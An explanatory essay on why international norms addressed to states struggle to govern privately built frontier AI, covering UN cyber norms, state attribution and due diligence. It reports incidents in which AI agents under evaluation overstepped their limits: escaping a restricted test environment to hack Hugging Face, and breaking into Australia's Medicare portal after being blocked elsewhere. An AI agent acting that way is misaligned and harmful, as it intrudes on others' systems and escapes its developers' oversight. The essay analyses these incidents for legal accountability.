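# Why states struggle to govern frontier AI models built by private companies

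## Frontier models, their private developers, and norms addressed to states

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build and test the leading ones and decide who may use them, but most international rules on security and technology govern the conduct of states. A government worried about what a foreign company's model might do will therefore find very few international rules that apply to the company.

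### The models and the companies

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers called parameters. In training, a company adjusts these numbers by running the program on enormous amounts of text and other data. "General-purpose" means that, unlike software built for one job, the same model can write code, draft a contract or plan an experiment. "At a given time" means that a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

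Legislators want a firmer line than that and have mostly based it on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York. At least 30 models had crossed the European threshold by June 2025, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Sexton, and the projection for 2030 is 357, which are unlikely all to be near the frontier. EU regulators may also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, which keeps their definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". The two American laws have no explicit provision of that kind.

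The developer is the company that trains a model and controls its release. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different developer. Five of the developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), one is French (Mistral) and one is Chinese (DeepSeek). The models on the list have dated quickly, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the list of countries is likely to change more slowly. A developer's home state is the state where it is incorporated or mainly operates, so these seven developers have three home states. The other 190 members of the United Nations could become only affected states for these models, meaning states that suffer harm from a model developed elsewhere.

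### The threats in outline

Governments worry most about cyber attack. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published the results of an exercise on a simulated company network that it had hardened against intruders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, without human help or a planted attack path. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The median run of the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network in person, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The result is good evidence of skill against automated defences, but weaker evidence of how the models would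 do against a real organisation with staff watching the alarms.

A second worry is that a model could help someone without the necessary training make a biological weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than before because, by its own judgement, it could no longer rule out the model giving that kind of help to people with a basic technical background.

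AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human oversight, may act outside their instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The Indian Express reported that the breach's status under European law was unclear, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. The harm came while the models were still unreleased and in the developer's hands, whereas misuse is usually pictured as a criminal or a hostile government getting hold of a released product.

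In all three cases, much depends on what companies decide to train, how they test it, how securely they contain it and whom they let use it. Anthropic made one such decision when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Separating two properties of a rule that discussions often conflate helps show how international rules relate to these decisions.

### Binding force and addressee

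A norm is a standard of conduct that a community expects its members to meet. Norms among states may or may not be legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have consented to it. Customary law is unwritten and arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds every state except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. A voluntary norm is an expectation that states have announced but not made into law.

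Treaties and customary rules differ from voluntary norms in the legal consequences of non-compliance. A state that breaches a treaty or a customary rule commits an internationally wrongful act. It must stop and make reparation, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps such as suspending an obligation towards the offender. Ignoring a voluntary norm exposes a state to criticism, but no legal claim follows from the norm alone.

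The other property of a norm is its addressee, the person or body it directs to act or refrain from acting.

- Developers shall report dangerous software flaws.
- States shall require developers to report dangerous software flaws.
- States should encourage the reporting of dangerous software flaws.

The first is addressed to companies. The second is addressed to states, but it is an implementing duty because a state can comply only by passing and enforcing domestic rules that bind companies, so companies end up with an obligation too. The third is also addressed to states, but a state could satisfy it by publishing a leaflet, without binding companies. A state-directed norm is a rule, binding or voluntary, that is addressed to a state and not to a company or person. International law sometimes addresses individuals directly, as it does for war crimes, but it rarely addresses companies directly.

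Whether a norm is legally binding is separate from whom it addresses. If states turned a voluntary norm addressed to them into a treaty with the same wording, they would bind themselves more tightly but place no new obligations on AI companies. At UN talks on cyber security in July 2026, the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session. Other states could meet that demand in full without imposing any obligation on a developer.

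### Eleven norms for states

The clearest set of norms for states in this area came out of those UN talks and predates the current generation of AI. *UN Norms*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the negotiations to Russia's 1998 proposal for a binding agreement, which did not win consensus. A first group of government experts failed to agree in 2004. Later groups had more success, and in 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The General Assembly then called on all member states to be guided by the report.

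The norms concern information and communications technologies, or ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and what runs on them. Two tell states what not to do to one another: damage critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, in breach of their legal obligations, or harm another state's computer emergency response teams. One tells them not to let others misuse their territory. The remaining eight call on states to

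- cooperate for stability and security,
- weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident,
- help one another against terrorists and criminals,
- respect human rights online,
- protect their own critical infrastructure,
- answer requests for help,
- look after the integrity of supply chains, and
- encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

The grammatical subject of each of the eleven norms is "States" or "A State". Companies, vendors and the private sector do not appear in the text of the norms themselves.

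Companies first appear in the commentary on the norms, which a new group of experts from 25 states provided in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). The group went through the norms one by one and suggested what a state might do to follow each. The experts wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", and that a norm does not prohibit anything the law otherwise allows.

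A working group open to all member states then continued the talks until 11 July 2025, when it adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus. States reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. The report records that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, and that states underscored the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. But these points appear in the chapter on threats, which recommends that states continue their discussions. RUSI's analysts consider the 2015 agreement the high point of the whole process and point out that the eleven norms do not deal with AI at all.

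In resolution 80/16, the General Assembly endorsed the talks' final report and with it a permanent body to continue them, known for short as the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists its five subjects: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states that lack capacity. It decides by consensus. It held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. Two smaller thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

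Three of the norms come closest to what a developer does.

### Territory

Under norm (c), a state should not "knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICTs. According to the 2021 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts, this expectation begins when the state becomes aware of such an act or another state notifies it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and end the activity. It need not monitor all activity on its networks, and if it lacks the means to act, it may ask other states or private companies for help. An incident that starts on its territory does not by itself make the state responsible.

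Under this norm, a company may be either the "non-State actor" that the state should not permit to misuse its territory or the helper with the technical skill. The norm sets no expectations for the company itself in either role.

Suppose a developer in state A runs its model on its own servers, and criminals elsewhere rent access and use it to break into hospitals in state C. C notifies A. As the experts read the norm, A should acknowledge the notice, investigate and take reasonable steps, which in practice probably means getting the developer to close the accounts. This is useful, but the norm applies only once the harm is under way and A knows about it, so it gives A no reason to have the model tested before anyone can rent it.

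The wording also poses a difficulty. Strictly speaking, an internationally wrongful act is a breach by a state, so ordinary criminals do not commit one. A could answer that the norm does not apply until C shows that some government is behind the attack. The experts evidently meant something wider, since they wrote of non-state actors committing such acts, but they kept the term. They also did not describe the norm as a legal obligation, although some commentaries, such as CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, treat it as an application of a binding customary duty.

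### Supply chains and malicious tools

Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the ICT products they buy, and should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions such as backdoors.

This norm comes closer than the other ten to having states regulate companies. The measures in the 2021 United Nations report include requiring vendors to build safety and security into the design of their products and maintain both throughout the products' life. The report also mentions laws against inserting hidden functions or exploiting flaws in products, and independent certification. In 2025 states added that manufacturers should put product security ahead of speed to market. They were writing about ICT products in general, but the point seems to fit the AI industry well.

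But the experts used weak language, writing that states "can consider" these measures and should "encourage" the private sector to play "an appropriate role". A developer faces an actual duty only if its home state takes an optional item from the commentary on a voluntary norm and makes it law. A state that does none of this can still say, with some justification, that it has followed the norm in its own way. States insisted in the 2025 United Nations report that each of them decides how to implement the norms.

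The part of the norm on ICT products fits frontier models reasonably well, since a model is plausibly an ICT product. The part on malicious tools fits less well. A malicious tool, in the usual sense, is something like ransomware or spyware, whose main use is to do harm. A general-purpose model that can break into a network can also find its weaknesses so that the owner can fix them, and the same company sells the model to students and accountants. States agreed in 2025 that technologies are neutral in themselves. They did propose safeguards on the trade in commercial intrusion tools, which is perhaps the closest analogy, but a developer would reply that it does not sell such tools.

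### Reporting vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. Under norm (j), states should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and should share information about available remedies. The 2021 United Nations report describes the intended practice, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw, the maker of the product and emergency teams work together so that the public learns of the flaw in an orderly way. States could set up legal frameworks for handling flaws, curb the commercial trade in them and protect researchers who look for them in good faith. They could also draw up guidance and incentives with industry.

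In that description, companies make the faulty product, often find the flaw, and write the repair. The state's role is to make it easier and safer for them to behave well.

That division of labour was sensible when flaws came to light one at a time. But a developer might find during internal tests that its new model has turned up several thousand unknown flaws in software that hospitals and banks use around the world. It would then have to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait for repairs, whether to inform governments other than its own, and when to release the model. Norm (j) gives the developer no guidance on these decisions. Under the norm, the home state should encourage reporting, and it may well have done so years earlier with a policy written for individual researchers.

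### Who may speak at the Global Mechanism

If companies hold the knowledge, states have reason to include them, but the Global Mechanism began badly on this. Businesses, non-governmental organisations and universities may apply to attend its plenaries, but any single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reported that 50 of 92 applicants were blocked, 43 of them by Russia. The 50 included think tanks, universities and cybersecurity companies, as well as the organisations to which Hakmeh and Kaspar belong.

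States argued about the exclusion of organisations on the first morning, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Canada, the EU, Mexico, Japan and others complained about the objections, which states had agreed to use "judiciously". Kiribati's delegate said that a small island state has few experts at home and often depends on the excluded organisations. Russia replied that the rules gave every state the right to object, and that the bodies it had refused spread politicised accusations about cyber attacks. It also complained that others had blocked Russian organisations. Estonia explained that it had blocked one, the security firm Positive Technologies, on behalf of the EU because of the firm's links to the Russian security service. Estonia had published its reasons. The chair said that she had consulted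 all eight objecting states and that none had changed its mind.

States also still disagree about whether the objections apply to the thematic groups. China and Iran say the objections do or should apply. Canada, the United Kingdom, Colombia and several others say the groups are informal and open to everyone.

Russia is not alone in making a case for keeping companies and campaigners at a distance from negotiations. RUSI's analysts argue that states with advanced cyber forces will not discuss a basic element of their power in front of such outsiders, so wider participation makes serious agreement less likely. They describe a 2013 dinner where the host, a large American technology company, invited the assembled negotiators to speak and none did. The argument is strong for espionage and offensive operations, but much weaker for supply chains and vulnerabilities, where most of the subject is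 what companies do.

Even so, the dispute has limited bearing on AI developers. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), but none of the seven developers on Sexton's list signed under its own name. Admission also would not have changed what anyone is expected to do under the norms. A developer at the plenary could inform the rules but would not be bound by them. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, outside participants have a strictly consultative role, and only states negotiate and make decisions.

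AI came up repeatedly that week. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary of the plenary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists France, Japan and Brazil among the states that described AI as a force multiplier, which speeds up attacks and makes them possible for people with few resources. It also records a request, from states it does not name, not to duplicate discussions in other UN processes, such as those on the impact and governance of AI. By contrast, the campaign group Access Now asked the Mechanism to take up cyber risks connected with AI, as CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reported, and Thailand proposed AI security as a topic for the thematic groups.

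The request is reasonable on practical grounds, since diplomats from small missions cannot attend every meeting. But with it, the body in charge of the eleven norms will probably keep treating AI as something attackers use, and leave the conduct of the companies that make it to other meetings.

### The gap

Companies decide how to train, test, secure and release frontier models, but the international norms that bear on the resulting dangers are addressed to states. These norms affect the companies' decisions only where a state is willing and able to make the companies comply.

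Suppose that a model from a developer in state A has done serious damage in state B, and that A did nothing beforehand. A's inaction could have any of four causes, which are hard to tell apart from outside.

- **No rule.** A may have had no international obligation to supervise its developer, in which case it broke none.
- **No reach.** B may have had a perfectly good law on the subject, and no means of enforcing it against a company whose staff, money and computers are all abroad.
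- **No knowledge.** Neither government may have known what the model could do, because only the developer had tested it.
- **No will.** A may have had the law, the power and the information, and still have preferred not to slow down a company that it regards as a national asset.

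## Attribution: when a company's conduct counts as the state's

Under international law, a company's home state is not normally responsible for what the company does. Attribution is the legal test for the exceptions. If a developer's conduct passes the test, the home state is as responsible as if one of the state's ministries had acted. Otherwise, an affected state needs a different complaint against the home state, such as a failure to prevent the harm.

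The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles with commentary by a UN body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. States have not turned them into a treaty, but courts treat the main ones as customary law. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

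Cyber security specialists also use "attribution" to mean finding out who was behind an intrusion. In the case of Australia's Medicare portal, the developer itself identified who was behind it, so only the legal question of whether the conduct counts as a state's remains.

### The agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, to look up totals on the use of health care. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian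 Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. By then it was 19 June in eastern Australia, so some accounts give that date.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during a review of past agent runs, and notified Australia on 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counted 54 days from entry to discovery and another 30 to the notice. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed the notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff there first saw it the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear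 for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or established ongoing access. The portal did not hold the most sensitive material anyway. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, explained that it contained only aggregate data and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, the Cyprus Mail reported. A later government review found no access to sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

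Accounts differ on what OpenAI's models did elsewhere in Australia. Albanese named three other sites they may have visited: the Institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Information Age reported at the time that Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (Common Dreams, 2026) relayed a Guardian report that the models had tried to breach all three. The documents that emerged in November support the Guardian's account of at least the Institute, although a failed attempt is consistent with Marles's narrower claim that the models obtained only public information.

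Australian ministers described the intrusion as unacceptable, though Marles called its impact "relatively minor". Albanese said that the agent had run into blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long to tell the government. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers for an evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". It apologised in late September and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the intrusion had broken no current Australian law and that the government planned new ones.

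An agent is not a person in law, so the intrusion counts as the conduct of OpenAI, which was running the agent, although both Albanese and OpenAI spoke of the agent as the one that acted. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault, so OpenAI's lack of intent does not settle the matter. Whether intent matters depends on the particular obligation. The remaining question is whether OpenAI's conduct was also the conduct of the United States.

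Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, first reported the July intrusion into its systems as an attack by an autonomous agent system. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. To test the models' hacking skills, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The company called the incident "unprecedented", and many observers thought this language shifted the blame from executives and engineers to a rogue machine. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update. But Hugging Face is based in the United States, so no foreign state had an obvious claim, which makes the Medicare case the better test of attribution.

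### State organs and public powers

Under article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's. Organs are the parts of government at every level, from the legislature to a local police station, and domestic law usually determines which bodies qualify. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also treats a body as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. OpenAI has private investors and its own revenue and management, so it is not an organ in either sense.

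The answer would be different if a US government laboratory had run the same evaluation, even if the agent, the task and the damage were identical. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies article 4 directly to any system that a state's own organ fields, whatever carried out the individual action. Under article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the United States could not have avoided attribution by pointing out that nobody intended the model to enter the portal.

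Article 5 also attributes to the state the conduct of bodies outside the government that its law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", when they act in that capacity. The Commission's examples include airlines that carry out some immigration checks and private security firms that guard prisons. A developer's importance to the economy or to national security does not bring it under Article 5. Looking up medicine spending is not a governmental power, and nothing suggests that American law had delegated any such power to OpenAI for its evaluation.

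Article 5 could apply to a developer in other circumstances. Congress might, for example, authorise a company to probe the networks of power plants and hospitals for weaknesses, giving it a legal right of entry that ordinary firms lack. If the company's agent then strayed into a hospital network in Canada, the company would be exercising a public power when it made the mistake. Article 7 covers such companies as well as state organs, so the mistake would probably be attributable to the United States.

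### Instructions, direction or control

Private developers are most likely to come under article 8, which attributes to a state the conduct of a person or group that is in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the act that caused the harm. A close relationship between the state and the company is not enough in itself.

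In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered how much control a state must have over an armed group for the group's conduct to count as the state's. Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court accepted that the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras, and had helped select their targets and plan their operations, but held that this was not enough to attribute their violations to the United States. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support of the contras, which was a separate breach of international law.

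The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in *Tadić* (1999), the war crimes case of a Bosnian Serb, Duško Tadić. The chamber had to decide whether the fighting in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. It held that a state is responsible for the conduct of an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group. Under this test, the state must not only pay for and equip the group but also help to organise, coordinate or plan its general military activity, though it need not direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the chamber still required the state to have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards.

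The test for state responsibility is effective control. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice held that article 8 reflects customary law and that *Nicaragua* gives the right test. It rejected overall control for this purpose, partly because the tribunal in *Tadić* was trying an individual and had not needed to decide when states are responsible. The Court also thought that overall control left too weak a connection between the conduct of a state's own organs and its responsibility. It left open whether the looser test was suitable for classifying armed conflicts. The Court didn't attribute the genocide to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent it.

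The Medicare intrusion falls well short of effective control. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that American officials chose the task, supervised the run or even knew about it. OpenAI itself took 54 days to notice. Stone also reports that OpenAI's agents made attempts against US government sites, which makes it unlikely that Washington was directing them. The intrusion would probably fail the overall control test too, because there is no sign that the government helped plan or coordinate OpenAI's evaluations.

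Article 8 depends on the control a state actually exercises over the conduct, so a power to intervene that the state did not use is not enough. If it were, nearly every act of a regulated company would become an act of the state. An affected state might still argue that the United States can control its developers, citing a June 2026 US directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The directive was an act of a state organ and attributable to the United States, but being able to issue such directives does not make a developer's other conduct attributable under article 8.

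### Conduct that a state adopts as its own

Under article 11, conduct that was not the state's at the time becomes attributable "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the militants were not acting for Iran when they first took the building. But Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and announced that it would continue until Iran's demands were met. The Court treated the occupation from that point on as an act of Iran.

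The Commission distinguishes adopting an act from merely supporting or endorsing it. A government that says it understands why someone did something, or is glad that they did, has not adopted the act as its own. Public accounts of the Medicare intrusion report neither approval nor adoption by the United States, so article 11 adds nothing to Australia's case.

### Changing the facts

**The agent runs under a defence contract.** Suppose the Pentagon had paid for the evaluation. A contract alone would not change the answer, because money and equipment did not suffice in *Nicaragua*. A contract for this very task, research on medicine spending, probably wouldn't either. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But if the state has effective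 control of the operation, the conduct remains attributable to it even when those people ignore particular instructions.

The answer changes if military staff run the agent themselves. The company has supplied a tool, and the people using it are an organ of the state. Articles 4 and 7 apply, and it should not matter that a private developer built the model or that the agent did something the staff had not expected. In practice the two arrangements may be hard to tell apart, for example if the developer's engineer adjusts the agent while an officer sets its tasks. A court would have to look at who was actually directing the run, and the contract might not settle that.

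**Officials order the test.** If American officials told OpenAI to break into the Medicare portal, the intrusion would be attributable to the United States under article 8. If they told OpenAI only to measure how well its agents do research, an intrusion during the test probably would not be attributable, because the article's commentary excludes conduct that is only incidental to an operation and has escaped the state's direction or control.

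In a harder case between these, officials learn that earlier agents broke into websites when they could not find an answer, then order a test on the open internet without safeguards. They have ordered a procedure that they know is likely to produce an intrusion, though they have not asked for one. Australia could argue that the break-in was part of the operation as officials designed it, and the United States could argue that it was an accident. Existing cases do not settle the point. Australia's argument would be stronger if the officials had also chosen the target sites, watched the run and been able to stop it.

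**The government later endorses the intrusion.** A president's remark that the intrusion showed how good American AI is would offend Australia but would not amount to adoption, and neither would a refusal to investigate OpenAI. It would amount to adoption if the government declared that the operation was carried out in its name, or took over the agent's access to the portal and decided to keep using it. The words "to the extent" allow for partial adoption, so a government that took over the access in October might be responsible for what happened from then on but not for the original entry in June.

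**Another state steals the model and uses it.** If another state's intelligence service copies the model and runs it against the portal, the intrusion is that state's conduct under article 4. It is not attributable to the United States, even though an American company built the model. The United States might still face a claim that it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the theft, but that claim would concern its own omission. Identifying the culprit would again be difficult, because the thief would be running the model on its own computers, so OpenAI would have no logs of the run to hand over, and the thief would presumably deny involvement.

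Even if Australia proved attribution, it would still have to show a breach. States disagree about whether entering another state's computers is unlawful in itself when it does little damage. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state is a violation, whatever its effects, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The African Union was speaking for 55 states. The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert restatement of the law, takes a contrary position. A small intrusion like this one would be unlawful on the French and African view if the United States had carried it out, but on the narrower view Australia might lose the case even after proving attribution.

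### The argument for a looser test

Effective control is a test for relationships between people. In *Nicaragua*, the Court could look for operations by contra commanders that American officials had directed. But an autonomous agent may take a harmful step that no person chose. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody at OpenAI chose the Medicare portal as a target. If the developer did not direct the specific act, a government backing the developer will rarely have done so. A state could therefore fund a developer, give it computers and a broad objective, and deny responsibility for each intrusion that followed.

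One response would be to apply the overall control test to AI developers. This would catch a government that helped to plan a company's operations without supervising each one, and it would make deniable arrangements less attractive. A more radical response would be to rely on foreseeability. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law increasingly uses objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability to maintain accountability. The article distinguishes factual causation, meaning the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which also requires the link to be sufficiently direct and foreseeable.

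Foreseeability is an attractive test because it does not require an order from the state, but it still requires some state conduct that caused the harm. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, any government could foresee that a capable agent might break into a server during a test. In the Medicare case, however, the most that Australia could point to is that the United States allowed OpenAI to operate and did not stop the test. Treating this as enough would equate failing to regulate a company with carrying out the intrusion.

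Critics of a looser test can therefore reply that it would make states answer for private acts they could not control. The US government could not have stopped a run that OpenAI did not notice for weeks. If the intrusion were attributable to the United States and unlawful, Australia could demand reparation and, failing that, take countermeasures. Under the same test, Australia would have to answer for the agents of its own companies. Supporters could point out that states already answer for soldiers who disobey orders, but a state recruits its soldiers, trains them and gives them their authority, and it does none of this for a private laboratory's staff.

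A looser control test might also discourage oversight. Suppose one government places inspectors inside its developers, helps plan their safety tests and provides secure computers for them, while another leaves its developers alone. Under overall control, the first government is closer than the second to being responsible for whatever goes wrong, so a careful legal adviser might tell it to withdraw its inspectors. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, but it is difficult to separate from the rest of a developer's research. A test of a model's hacking skill, for example, can also show how to improve that skill.

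Some scholars think that autonomy makes state responsibility harder to justify. Verfassungsblog (2024) discusses Jaemin Lee's argument that AI systems may eventually exceed human control so far that it would be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled. The note replies that the existing rules of attribution can cover current and future systems. This seems right for systems that states operate themselves, since article 4 does not require an official to approve each action. But the reply does not help an affected state when the operator is a private company acting on its own account.

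For that situation, overall control is probably too modest a change, since it would not alter the Medicare result, and responsibility based on nationality or foreseeability alone goes too far. States could still agree on a special rule for AI. Viñuales's *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration* treats special treaty-based rules of attribution separately from the general ones. But the United States and China would have to join such a treaty, and so accept responsibility for companies they do not run. They might more readily accept a duty to take reasonable precautions, which would make them responsible only for their own carelessness.

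## Due diligence: a state's duty to prevent harm by companies on its territory

A home state that did not direct a company may still be responsible for failing to restrain it. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activity on its territory or under its control from harming other states. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the company's conduct. Similarly, the International Court of Justice found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not for the genocide itself.

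Under this duty, a state affected by an AI agent's intrusion would point to a law that the developer's home state never passed, an inspection it never made or a warning it never sent. It would not need to show that officials had directed the developer, because legislatures and regulators are state organs and their omissions are the state's own. The International Court of Justice said in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the question of attributing private actors' conduct to a state "does not arise" where the complaint is that the state failed to regulate them.

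The duty is one of conduct, not of result. A state that took every reasonable step has complied even if the harm happened anyway.

### From a smelter to the climate

The duty grew out of a dispute over fumes that a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent across the border into the United States. The two governments agreed in 1935 to arbitrate. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), the tribunal held that a state may not let anyone on its territory injure a neighbour's land or people with fumes when the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing" evidence establishes the injury.

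*Corfu Channel* (1949) extended the idea beyond pollution. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships in 1946 and killed 44 sailors. The Court held Albania responsible for not warning the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. It inferred from Albania's close watch over the strait that the government must have known about them. It relied partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

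In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must pass rules and enforce them vigilantly, and it must assess the likely cross-border effects of a risky project beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

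The International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities in 2001, the same year as its articles on state responsibility. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) sets out the main rule that states must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to reduce the risk. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The rule applies even when the activity is lawful, which matters for AI because training a powerful model breaks no rule of international law. But the Commission limited these articles to physical harm to keep the subject manageable.

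The International Court of Justice's climate opinion contains the fullest recent account of the duty. Simmons & Simmons' briefing *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the opinion as non-binding but authoritative guidance on existing law. In the Court's view, a state needs a national system of legislation, procedures and enforcement that covers both private and public operators. It may breach its duty by granting fossil fuel licences and subsidies, or by failing to limit private emissions. The wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its duty, not the emission itself. If the duty extends to frontier AI, most of this would transfer easily, but the Court was writing only about the environment.

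### The argument for a duty to regulate frontier AI

The argument that home states are already obliged to regulate their frontier developers has four premises.

1. States owe one another a legal duty of due diligence.
2. The duty covers private conduct, and it arises from a risk of harm, before any harm has happened.
3. Frontier AI development creates a foreseeable risk of serious harm abroad.
4. Home states have the means to reduce that risk.

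If all four premises are true, a home state that does nothing to regulate its developers is in breach of its duty. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it requires the state to take some reasonable action but not to pass any particular law.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest version of the argument and apply it to the gravest harm, human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, and claim only that the probability is not zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

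Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue that an uncertain risk can give rise to a legal duty. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the harm could be significant and delay could make it irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment. The Court has not gone that far. In its climate opinion, precaution guides what a state must do under its duty to prevent environmental harm, but the Court did not say that precaution creates duties in other fields.

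The other half of Druzin and colleagues' argument concerns the right to life. Under human rights law, a state must not kill people unlawfully and must also take reasonable steps to protect them from others, including companies. They conclude that this duty to protect requires states to regulate AI even while the threat remains unproven.

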